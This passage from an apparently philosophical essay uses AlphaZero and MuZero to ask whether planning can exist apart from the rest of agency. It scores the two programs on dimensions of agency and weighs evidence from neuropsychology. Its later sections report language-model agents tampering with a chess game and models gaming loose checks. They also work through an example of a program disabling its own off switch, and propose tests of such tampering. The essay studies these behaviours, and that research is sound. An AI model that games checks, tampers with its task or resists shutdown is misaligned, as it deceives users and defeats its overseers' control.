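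The network also encodes whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, so AlphaZero's network, like Lc0's, does some lookahead of its own. In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a probe may detect something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself.

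Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared lines of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for the simplest vector *v* that separated them:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

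Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step *t* of the preferred and the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. The vector represents something the preferred line has more of throughout. For something the preferred line avoids, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the rest because these concepts were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's own games.

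Four grandmasters tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. An earlier version of the paper, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the scores:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per set | Before | After |
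|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but hardly conclusive. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines.

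One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to drive the bishop away. The bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached in one move, but the pawn's advance has left a weakness near Black's king. In one line, this weakness makes a queen sacrifice work, and White stands better despite getting only a knight and a bishop for the queen. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved.

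The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the detour clever because it provokes a pawn move.

### Whether these states are beliefs

The grandmaster could state the reason for the bishop move. AlphaZero's network and search contain the information behind that reason, but this makes it a belief only if the information plays the right role. Dung adopts an account by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, which asks for three things:

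- The system's information is sufficiently separate from its motivation, and it can combine with other information and with different motives.
- The information has some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties.
- The system is sensitive to new information, can group what belongs together, and adjusts its information in the light of new evidence.

AlphaZero does best on structure. Its network encodes threats, open lines and king safety, which are properties of particular pieces and squares. Some evidence suggests that this information also influences its play. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the vector for a familiar strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. However, they ran this test on concepts that people had labelled, not on the newly discovered ones.

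AlphaZero does worse at adjusting to evidence. Within a single search, new evaluations change the average value of a move, which is a kind of revision. But the network stays fixed after training, so a network mistake that the search corrects in one game will still be there in the next. Kasirzadeh and McGeer cite the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that a skilled agent, unlike a creature of habit, is still learning as it performs. By that measure, AlphaZero was skilled during training, but its play in a match is closer to an elaborate habit.

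The most serious gap is that what these systems learn is not separate from their motivation. A person who sees a threat of checkmate can use that knowledge to defend, to lose on purpose or to teach a beginner. AlphaZero's network turns the same information into a policy and a value for one purpose only, and little of it would carry over to another, as the reversal of win and loss shows. The rules in AlphaZero's search could serve any objective, but programmers supplied them. MuZero learned its model, but only by predicting rewards, values and policies, so its information was tied to its objective from the start.

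AlphaZero's internal states therefore resemble beliefs in their content, but much less in how the system uses them. Dung thinks some current or near-future systems of this type could conceivably meet the conditions, but AlphaZero and MuZero appear to fall short. Someone who accepts Butlin's weaker notion can still say that they act for reasons, if this means only that predicted consequences guide their choices.

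### Plans and commitments

People who act for reasons also form intentions, which Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes as commitments. Someone who has decided to visit a friend in March stops weighing up whether to go and starts planning how to get there. They can still change their mind, but they tend not to reconsider without good reason, and their later choices have to fit around the decision.

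AlphaZero does not commit to a plan. Its search may favour a line ten moves long, but the program plays only the first move, then searches again after the opponent's reply and can choose a different line. Its moves may still seem to follow a plan because the same network, evaluating a slightly later position, usually rates the same continuation highly.

This has the advantage that AlphaZero never continues with a plan merely because it has started it. The disadvantage appears when several plans are equally good. Ruoss and colleagues' network drifted between winning plans, and Lc0 shuffled its pieces in won endgames. A player who had settled on one way of winning would have avoided both problems.

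*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that Bratman's account is at fault. It challenges his claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it prompts a switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. In reinforcement learning, planning means simulating future decisions with a model. This simulation is the deliberation, so an intention can at best arise alongside it. Since the value of each option depends on the steps that lead to it, the planner selects means and ends together.

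The abstract's evidence comes from people as well as programs. In experiments with two-stage choices, people's first choice reflects how likely each option is to lead to each second stage and what they can expect to gain there. This suggests they simulate both stages before committing to either.

AlphaZero supports part of this challenge. It plans extremely well without first forming an intention, so planning in the sense of simulation does not depend on commitment. It gives less support on means and ends, because it never chooses its final end, and the intermediate aims it selects, such as winning a rook, are already means to victory.

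It also doesn't follow that people could do without commitments. A two-stage choice in a laboratory is over quickly and takes little effort to reconsider. A trip in March involves tickets, time off work and a friend who is expecting a visitor, and reconsidering it every morning would be exhausting. Bratman's theory is largely about how people with limited time coordinate their actions over weeks and with one another. AlphaZero has no one to coordinate with, and it can reconsider everything at every move.

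## The two programs scored on each dimension of agency

"AlphaZero" can mean the neural network, the network with its search, or the training process that produced the network. The three get different scores, so anyone rating AlphaZero must first choose one.

### What to score

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the same problem arises for every system. Under their definition, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition involves a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

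The boundary most clearly depends on how one describes the system. In an example that goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what they are doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes one includes in the description. Goals are harder to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of being set to 20 degrees. Whether a program is adaptive depends on what kind of change counts. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if the program itself has to change.

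These choices seem less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say. If someone opens a window, a working thermostat responds and a broken one doesn't, so an experiment can at least rule out some descriptions. A cell's boundary may not be a matter of choice either, but we do choose where to draw AlphaZero's. The scores are still meaningful, just as a car's speed is meaningful even though it is relative to the road.

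For the two programs, there are three obvious places to draw the boundary:

| What one scores | What it includes | Does it run a tree search? | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone | The parameters that produce a policy and a value | No | No |
| The finished player | The network and the search, plus the rules in AlphaZero's case | Yes | No |
| The training process | The player, its practice games, the scoring code and the updates to the network | Yes | Yes |

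AlphaZero trained and played on different hardware. Silver and colleagues dedicated 64 chips to updating its network, which does not change during a match. Schrittwieser and colleagues also describe planning, acting and training as separate processes in MuZero.

The network alone would score lower on goal-directedness and planning, since a policy without search works much like a habit. The training process would score higher on autonomy, because it keeps learning, but it is an odd candidate for an agent. It includes thousands of copies of both players and is not itself a player in any match.

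The scores below are for the trained player in one game, because that is what chooses the moves. Its past learning still counts towards autonomy, because Dung asks how far a system relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designers put in. An adult who learned to swim as a child relies on past learning in the same way.

### Scores on Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes levels but does not assign numbers, so these scores are only illustrative. A 0 means the system falls short of the minimal level, a 3 means it reaches the high level, and 1 and 2 are for weaker and stronger cases in between. The last column is for a typical language-model agent of 2026, a large language model that can use tools such as a web browser.

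| Dimension | AlphaZero | MuZero | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 3: compares moves by their predicted outcomes | 2: does the same, but adjusts slowly when rewards change | 1: returns a room to a set temperature | 1: seeks food and avoids harm | 3: can switch goals when someone describes a new one |
| Autonomy | 1: taught itself to play, but people start every game | 1: also learned its own model of the game, but people start every game | 1: switches the heating on unprompted, but learns nothing | 2: starts and sustains its own activity, but inherits most of its responses | 2: works for hours unaided, but usually waits for a first prompt |
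| Efficacy | 1: affects only a game | 1: affects only a game | 3: heats a real room without help | 3: swims and feeds without help | 2: acts directly on real computer systems, but seldom on physical objects |
| Planning | 3: weighs moves by how the game will end | 3: matches AlphaZero at the board games | 0: has not learned that one step can make a later one possible | 0: has a memory of only a few seconds | 3: divides long projects into steps and revises them |
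| Intentionality | 0: cannot review its reasons | 0: cannot review its reasons | 0: has no beliefs | 0: has no beliefs | 1: can state and revise reasons, though they may not be what drives its behaviour |

Several of these scores are debatable. AlphaZero's 3 for goal-directedness rests on its design, which Dung accepts as evidence alongside behaviour. Judged by behaviour alone, it would probably get a 2, because if winning and losing were swapped, it would change its play only when its search could reach the end of the game.

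The planning scores also depend on what kind of planning one compares. Dung says that knowing AlphaGo runs a Monte Carlo search is enough to know it has some planning ability, but that knowledge isn't enough to determine how much. AlphaZero and a language-model agent both get a 3 here, for rather different achievements. AlphaZero plans superbly within a single game, which lasts a few hours at most, while a language-model agent may play chess badly and still carry out a project that takes days.

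Counterintuitively, the thermostat scores 3 for efficacy and AlphaZero only 1, because Dung's criterion concerns whether a system acts on the physical world unaided, not how much it can do there. The thermostat also has minimal goal-directedness, so on this account it is an agent, though a very limited one.

The language-model agent's efficacy depends on how closely people still supervise it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, in mid-2026. OpenAI did not notice at the time and confirmed it in September. An agent that does this unnoticed has more efficacy than a chatbot that only gives advice, but it still acts mainly through computers.

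### Why autonomy needs two scores

AlphaZero and the thermostat both score 1 for autonomy, for nearly opposite reasons. Dung's dimension covers both acting without being prompted and relying on what one has learned, so a single number hides the difference between them. AlphaZero learned almost everything it knows about playing well, but it does nothing until someone starts a game. The thermostat learned nothing, but it turns the heating on at four in the morning without anyone asking.

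Whether the two programs act without prompting depends on the time span considered. Dung gives a game-playing reinforcement learning program as an example of minimal autonomy, since such programs keep acting in a virtual world without prompts. MuZero fits this description while an Atari game is running. AlphaZero fits it less well, because it waits for its opponent's move much as a chatbot waits for a message. Over a whole day, neither program does anything unless a person sets up a game, whereas a bacterium acts without anyone starting it.

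This ambiguity helps explain why published ratings of AlphaGo disagree. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, lists it as a fully autonomous system, meaning one that operates independently in a changing environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its autonomy as only intermediate, because people start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. Tallam's description fits the play itself, while the lower rating also covers the work people do around the games.

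Other researchers have recognized that autonomy consists of several abilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, point out that a robot may navigate on its own and still depend on people for its goals. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has a separate dimension for thinking without an external prompt, which includes background processing and spontaneous ideas. AlphaZero would score 0 on this dimension because it computes nothing between games.

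But the same scale puts long-term planning and self-assigned objectives under one heading. AlphaZero is superhuman at planning in its games but cannot assign itself an objective, so an average of the two would describe it badly. Any dimension can hide a difference like this, and splitting all of them would produce an endless list. It makes sense to split a dimension only where doing so shows a difference between the systems being compared, as it does with autonomy for AlphaZero and a thermostat.

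### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of AlphaGo

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on each of their own dimensions:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These language models are old by 2026 standards, but AlphaGo's profile applies well to a finished copy of AlphaZero. In that profile, as in the scores above, efficacy is low because the program affects only a game.

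The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. A small impact gets a 1 in a simulated environment, a 2 in one where the system acts through people, and a 3 in a physical one. A thermostat would get 3 out of 5, which is more sensible than the top mark it gets on Dung's criterion. AlphaGo gets a 1 because the rules constrain it and it can affect only the outcome of a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that it has completely mastered this small domain. Someone who treated mastery as comprehensive control of a simulated environment would give it a 3, the same as Claude. The lower score seems right, since the opponent places half the stones and AlphaGo cannot change the rules.

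The two profiles differ most on planning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't score planning separately, so AlphaGo's planning counts only toward goal complexity, where the program scores 2 out of 5. A system scores 2 if it pursues a single goal through a complex sequence of actions, while a 3 requires it to break a complex goal into subgoals. AlphaGo's search compares moves by their effect on the chance of winning and never sets a subgoal. Because the profiles use different criteria, the same ability gets the highest score on one and a below-average score on the other.

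The generality score depends on whether we rate a trained copy or the training method. A system gets a 1 if it masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones. It gets a 2 if it masters a group of related tasks, such as playing board games, which is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example. A trained copy of AlphaZero gets a 1. The training method, which produced champions at chess, shogi and Go, would get a 2. MuZero's method also works for Atari games, so it arguably deserves more than a 2, but no trained copy of MuZero does.

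### Adding up the scores

Many people would still like to know which system is more of an agent overall. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a ladder of levels for AI systems, with thresholds for placing each system on it. It is named after a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Unlike energy, the dimensions of agency have no common unit, so anyone building a single scale of agency has to decide how much of one ability makes up for the lack of another.

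In Dung's order, AlphaZero scores 3, 1, 1, 3, 0 and the bacterium 1, 2, 3, 0, 0. If every dimension counts equally, AlphaZero wins by 8 to 6. If autonomy and efficacy count double, the bacterium wins by 11 to 10. More generally, suppose that these two dimensions have a weight of *w* and the other three a weight of 1:

AlphaZero: 6 + 2*w*

Bacterium: 1 + 5*w*

The bacterium moves ahead once *w* exceeds 5/3 (about 1.67). If AlphaZero gets the stricter score of 2 for goal-directedness, the threshold falls to 1.33. Neither threshold is extreme, and someone who sees agency mainly as acting independently in the world could easily choose a higher *w*.

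Another problem is that the scores only rank the systems on each dimension. A 3 for efficacy means more efficacy than a 2, but the step between them is not necessarily as large as a step in planning. If physical action without help earned a 6 instead of a 3, the order of the five systems on efficacy would stay the same, but with equal weights the bacterium would have a higher total than AlphaZero, 9 to 8.

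Dung's rule for overall comparisons avoids both problems. Under this rule, the system with more agency must be ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none. A system meets this condition exactly when it has the higher total under every set of positive weights, because being behind on even one dimension would put it behind overall if that dimension were weighted heavily enough. The rule also needs no common unit, because it never compares a point of planning with a point of efficacy.

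The price is that many pairs have no ranking. Of the ten pairs among the five systems in the first set of scores, the rule ranks four:

- The language-model agent has more agency than AlphaZero.
- The language-model agent has more agency than MuZero.
- AlphaZero has more agency than MuZero.
- The bacterium has more agency than the thermostat.

Each of the other six pairs compares one of the three AI programs with the bacterium or the thermostat. The programs score higher on planning and lower on efficacy, so the rule is inconclusive. Chai and Railton suggest that clusters of similar profiles may correspond to different types of agent, and these five systems fall into two groups.

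The rule also ranks three of the six pairs in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table. Claude and the Waymo car both have more agency than AlphaGo, and Claude has more than ChatGPT-3.5. The rule doesn't rank AlphaGo against ChatGPT-3.5, because AlphaGo scores higher on autonomy and lower on every other dimension.

A ranking under this rule can still depend on a single debatable score. AlphaZero ranks above MuZero only because it scores one point higher on goal-directedness. But MuZero had to learn more for itself, and in Atari games it acts without waiting for an opponent. If these differences raised its autonomy score from 1 to 2, neither program would have more agency overall.

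### Whether some weightings are better than others

A defender of a single scale can reply that the rule wrongly treats all weightings as equally good. Nobody would seriously count efficacy a thousand times as much as planning, so it should not matter that doing so would reverse a ranking.

The reply works best in an extreme case. The person with locked-in syndrome in Dung's example would score 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, and the thermostat scores 1, 1, 3, 0, 0. It is hard to accept that the rule cannot rank the person above the thermostat just because the thermostat scores higher on efficacy. For the thermostat to reach a higher total, efficacy would have to count more than 3.3 times as much as each of the other dimensions, and it is hard to think of a good reason to give it that much weight.

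One way to justify weights is by the purpose of the comparison. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy as a rough guide to how much harm a system could do, and autonomy as a guide to how much oversight it needs, so a regulator could reasonably give both extra weight. A psychologist who studies foresight would care more about planning. Both weightings are defensible, but they can rank the same two systems differently, so this approach gives a separate scale for each purpose rather than a general one.

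Another way is to drop the weights and measure a single quantity. Wilson and colleagues criticise simple ladders of autonomy, but they propose one number, empowerment, as a practical measure of agency. Empowerment is how much a system's choice of action can affect what it expects to observe next. They tested the measure on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze with three possible actions. They altered the agent's internal model to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, and the measure distinguished between them.

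If each action has a different and predictable result, empowerment over one step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, AlphaZero's would be about 4.9 bits. A bacterium that either keeps swimming or tumbles has at most 1 bit, and so does a thermostat that turns the heating on or off. AlphaZero therefore scores well above both on this measure, without anyone choosing a weight.

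A program that knew the rules of chess but picked its moves at random would also have 4.9 bits of empowerment. Empowerment depends on the options a system has, not on how well it uses them, so it doesn't show whether the system pursues a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the measure only as a way to gauge efficacy, which seems the better use for it.

The most reasonable position lies between Dung's rule and a fixed scale. If one system comes out ahead under every reasonable weighting of the dimensions, it is fair to say that it has more agency, even if it is behind on one of them. That settles the comparison between the locked-in person and the thermostat, but not the one between AlphaZero and the bacterium, because a regulator who counted autonomy and efficacy double would put the bacterium ahead, while a psychologist interested in foresight would put AlphaZero ahead.

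## What the case shows about separating planning from agency

AlphaZero and MuZero plan extremely well and score low on most other dimensions of agency. This suggests an argument:

1. Both programs are superhuman planners at board games.
2. Neither program starts its own games, affects anything outside them or reviews its reasons.
3. Planning can therefore be separated from the rest of agency.

Whether the argument works depends on what "can be separated" means. It could mean any of three claims:

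- **The conceptual claim:** planning and the other dimensions are different concepts, so one can describe a system that has planning without the others.
- **The engineering claim:** people can build such a system.
- **The persistence claim:** planning stays separate from the other dimensions as systems become more capable and their worlds open up.

The conceptual claim that planning can be separated from agency doesn't depend on AlphaZero, because a coherent description of a system that plans without agency is enough to establish it. On Dung's account, however, planning requires at least minimal goal-directedness, so no system could plan without a goal. The argument should therefore conclude only that planning can be separated from autonomy, efficacy and acting for reasons, not from agency as a whole.

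One working example is enough to support the engineering claim, and DeepMind built two. The persistence claim needs much more evidence, because two distinct things can still increase together. Some tall people are light, but a growing child usually gains both height and weight.

AlphaZero provides a little evidence that planning can remain separate from the rest of agency as capability grows. During training, it went from random to superhuman play without gaining any new kind of action or a new objective. Its world stayed closed throughout, however, so the result is not evidence of what would happen in an open one.

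### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use dissociations in patients with brain damage to infer how the normal mind is structured. In a single dissociation, a patient does well on one task and badly on another. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern.

Davies's *Double Dissociation* gives an example from memory research. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM had normal short-term memory but could not form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Researchers then described KF, who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, which should have been impossible under that theory.

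A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones has not necessarily lost a separate system for rare words. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, reports the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's general point that if two abilities use the same system and one needs more of its resources, damage can remove the more demanding ability and leave the other.

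Even two opposite patterns can mislead. Suppose a single system performs two tasks, and two patients get these scores after damage to it:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20 | 40 |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. But B scores lower than A on both tasks, so different amounts of damage to the same system could explain the results. Ruling this out requires each patient to do better than the other on one of the tasks.

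AlphaZero and a bacterium meet this stricter condition. AlphaZero plans better, but the bacterium acts more independently and has more effect on the physical world.

The two halves of the comparison refute different ideas. AlphaZero shows that planning is not sufficient for a high level of autonomy or efficacy, and the bacterium shows that it is not necessary. The evidence is less complete for the other dimensions:

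| Dimension | Planning with little or none of it | A system that has it with little or no planning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Impossible on Dung's account | Bacterium, thermostat |
| Autonomy | AlphaZero, which learns for itself but starts nothing | Bacterium |
| Efficacy | AlphaZero | Bacterium, thermostat |
| Acting for reasons | AlphaZero | No clear case |
| Self-maintenance | AlphaZero | Bacterium |

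People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, come closest to filling the gap. One architect with such damage was asked to redesign a laboratory as a test. The architect understood the task, called it very simple and analysed it skilfully, but did not start on a preliminary design until two thirds of the session had passed. The architect seemed able to reflect on the problem but had trouble planning a solution, although some ability to plan remained.

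The bacterium may also plan to some degree. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that even the simplest organisms anticipate the consequences of their actions. If they are right, the double dissociation would still hold, because it requires only that AlphaZero plan better than the bacterium does.

### What the bacterium cannot show

Neuropsychologists assume that all normal minds have the same basic structure, and that damage can remove parts of this structure but not add new ones. The patients HM and KF can therefore count as two damaged versions of one design. These assumptions do not hold for AlphaZero and a bacterium, which never had a common design for damage to alter.

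The comparison between AlphaZero and the bacterium shows that planning and autonomy can occur separately in different systems, but not that they depend on separate parts in a system that has both. In the same way, a radiator gives heat without visible light and an LED lamp gives light with little heat, but a candle produces both from one flame.

Even within one system, a double dissociation does not prove that there are separate parts. Davies cites Shallice's example of two patients who are blind in different areas of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate visual system for each area. Similarly, *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can appear in neural networks with no separable components. Davies answers that a double dissociation supports the existence of separate parts only when separate parts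 are the best explanation for it.

Human cases would be better evidence about systems with every dimension of agency. *Apathy in Frontotemporal Degeneration* treats goal-directed behaviour as a combination of at least initiation, planning and motivation. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who do little on their own but respond well to outside prompts. They resemble AlphaZero, which does nothing until someone sets up a game. The parallel is only suggestive, since a patient who responds to prompts may still plan badly.

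Neither the bacterium nor these patients support the persistence claim, because that claim is about what happens to one kind of system as it improves and its world expands. The bacterium, for example, is a different kind of system from AlphaZero.

### If the programs are not agents

Some philosophers would reject the comparison. On the biological view, AlphaZero is not an agent because it does nothing to maintain itself. Jaeger and colleagues also hold that only organisms are true agents, since only they act on their own behalf and pursue their own goals. If AlphaZero has no agency, it cannot show that one part of agency can be separated from another.

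The original argument was that a system can plan superbly and have little agency of other kinds. If this objection is correct, the conclusion is stronger, because a system can plan superbly and have no agency at all. Planning is then not sufficient for even the most minimal agency.

A critic can avoid this conclusion by denying that AlphaZero plans. Dung's precondition gives this reply some support, because a system without goals cannot plan in Dung's sense. But AlphaZero still finds winning moves by working out their consequences. The critic would have to call this lookahead instead of planning, and would then have to accept that superhuman lookahead can exist without agency. The choice of word doesn't affect what else comes with that ability.

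### When someone has already framed the problem

A more serious objection is that planning in a closed world is a different ability from planning in an open one. Halina describes a classic puzzle in which people receive a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks and must attach the lit candle to a wall. One solution is to tack the box to the wall and use it as a shelf. People rarely think of this because they see the box only as a container.

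If a program received the same puzzle as a list of possible actions, including "tack the box to the wall" and "stand the candle on the box", a short search would find the solution. But whoever wrote the list would already have done the difficult part, which was noticing that the box could be a shelf.

Jaeger and colleagues call such a setting a small world. An organism lives in a large world, where it has to decide what is relevant before it can solve anything. They argue that no algorithm can fully do this, for two main reasons. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and a program that searched for the right list would need another list of candidates, which someone would also have to supply, and so on without end.

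Studies of brain damage suggest that the two kinds of planning differ in people too. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) reports on three patients who did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence but had severe difficulty dividing 15 to 30 minutes among several simple, open-ended tasks. They typically spent too long on one task. Later research found patients who struggled to plan a realistic trip but performed normally on tower puzzles, which have fixed rules and a specified goal. These are single dissociations, however, so open-ended planning may just be harder.

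The objection is a good reason to narrow the engineering claim. AlphaZero shows only that people can build closed-world planning without the rest of agency. MuZero goes slightly further because it learns which details of an Atari screen matter for predicting the score, but its designers still chose the screen, the actions and the score.

Jaeger and colleagues' claim about all algorithms is less convincing. Language-model agents in 2026 can turn a vague request into a long project and revise their plans along the way. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that these agents only imitate the ability to judge relevance, perhaps by drawing on judgements in human writing. But if the imitation produces good plans for unfamiliar problems, it is hard to see what practical limit remains.

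These agents are not evidence that the engineering claim holds in open worlds, because they also score higher than AlphaZero on efficacy, autonomy and acting for reasons. There is still no clear example of open-world planning without the rest of agency.

### The parts that nobody built

AlphaZero differs from a fuller agent in its objective, its actions and its information all at once. DeepMind never tried to build a version with the missing parts, so we can't tell whether planning would have led to them in other conditions. Because AlphaZero could only make moves in a game, the fact that it did nothing else doesn't show that it had no tendency to.

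This problem does not affect the engineering claim, since a planner built without autonomy still exists, whatever the reason it lacks autonomy. But the problem seriously weakens any argument from AlphaZero to the persistence claim, because the closed world could explain everything that AlphaZero does not do.

Another chess experiment suggests that the closed world explains much of why AlphaZero has never tampered with a game. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to win at chess, and some of the agents tampered with the game instead of playing it. Language models at the time were much weaker chess players than AlphaZero, so superior chess planning cannot explain why they tampered and AlphaZero never has. The agents could act on the computer that held the game. AlphaZero can only choose a move, so its clean record is not evidence that its planner would avoid tampering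 if it had the option.

The comparison is still imperfect because the systems differed in their training as well as their action sets. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of information about computers and cheating.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to changing one factor at a time. It studies specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one of its eight settings, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. A loose check tests only whether every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by making up an answer for the task with the empty file.

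They compared four pairs of models in the same settings. In each pair, one model came from the other through further training, mainly reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

They also varied how much reasoning six models did before answering. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

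These results suggest that when a shortcut is available, a better problem-solver is more likely to take it. They are not direct evidence about planning, because reasoning in words is not tree search and the extra training could have changed other things. Some models without that training also got stuck in the more complicated settings before reaching the point where gaming was possible.

### Whether the dimensions rise together in open worlds

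Planning is separate from the other dimensions of agency in the chess agents, but this separation may hold only in closed worlds. In open worlds, all of these dimensions may increase together.

AI safety researchers have described strongly goal-directed systems in terms of six abilities:

- Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: considering many possible courses of action, including long ones.
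- Consequentialism: choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: working as a unit to carry out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: adapting its plans when circumstances change.

AlphaZero is strong on planning and consequentialism, and it adapts well to whatever its opponent plays. It has no self-awareness in this sense, and its goals don't extend beyond one game, but in a closed world it needs neither self-awareness nor broader goals.

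In an open world, a system that understands its own place can plan around its limits, and one that considers distant effects can choose better long-term strategies. Training in rich, competitive environments would therefore tend to reward these abilities along with planning. Developers also have a commercial reason to encourage them, because a system that can handle a broad task with little supervision is worth more than one that needs constant instructions.

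A good planner might also gain some of the autonomy and efficacy it lacks. AlphaZero learned to win rooks because extra pieces help it win games. In an open world, money, computing power and access to other systems help with many goals, so a planner might learn to seek them in the same way. Dung thinks autonomy, efficacy and planning all plausibly make dangerous power-seeking more likely. People can limit a system that depends on them by withdrawing their help, but Dung warns that a system with little autonomy or efficacy might find ways to gain more over time.

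A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a chess program's world includes its own off switch. The program's position is worth 0.8 if the game continues, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the program off, which ends the game with a score of 0. The program can disable the switch, but doing so takes a turn and lowers the value of its position to 0.7.

If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a program that maximises its score will disable the switch. If the chance of a shutdown is only 10%, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the program will leave the switch alone.

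The program protects itself here although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It does so only because surviving helps it get a good score, so this is not self-maintenance in the biological sense. The same program would switch itself off if a shutdown counted as a win.

Even so, planning ability and agency need not increase together. The program could disable the switch only because its designers had put the switch in its world and given it a suitable action. A system trained mainly to answer questions could also become very knowledgeable without learning to pursue large goals of its own, since nothing in its training would reward that. DeepMind's AlphaProof searched an enormous range of possible proofs within a closed world.

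The evidence therefore supports the persistence claim only when people keep the system's objective, information and actions within narrow limits. Within those limits, planning can improve enormously without the rest of agency. AlphaZero provides no evidence that planning would stay separate without them, and the chess agents are a reason to doubt that it would.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

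The most direct test would give one planner a wider and wider set of actions inside a simulated computer, keeping its network, objective and amount of search the same:

| Stage | New actions | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond legal chess moves | A baseline |
| 2 | Resigning and choosing how long to think | Control over its own play |
| 3 | Disabling a simulated off switch | Self-protection as a means of winning |
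| 4 | Editing the file that stores the board | Tampering with the game |
| 5 | Starting new games | Activity that nobody requested |

MuZero would suit this experiment better than AlphaZero because it could learn what the new actions do. With AlphaZero, people would have to write rules for each new action. The program would also need new information, such as whether the switch is on. The researchers should first provide this information without the new actions, so that they can separate the effects of the two.

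A wider action set increases efficacy almost by definition, so it is more informative to test whether the program uses its new actions in ways that nobody rewarded directly. If MuZero does not tamper, that might be only because it never came across the right sequence of actions, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Starting some training games with a random choice of the new actions would reduce this problem.

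A second experiment would keep the action set the same and vary the search. Let *p*(*n*) be the share of games in which the program tampers when it runs *n* simulations per move. The contribution of search is then

*p*(800) − *p*(1)

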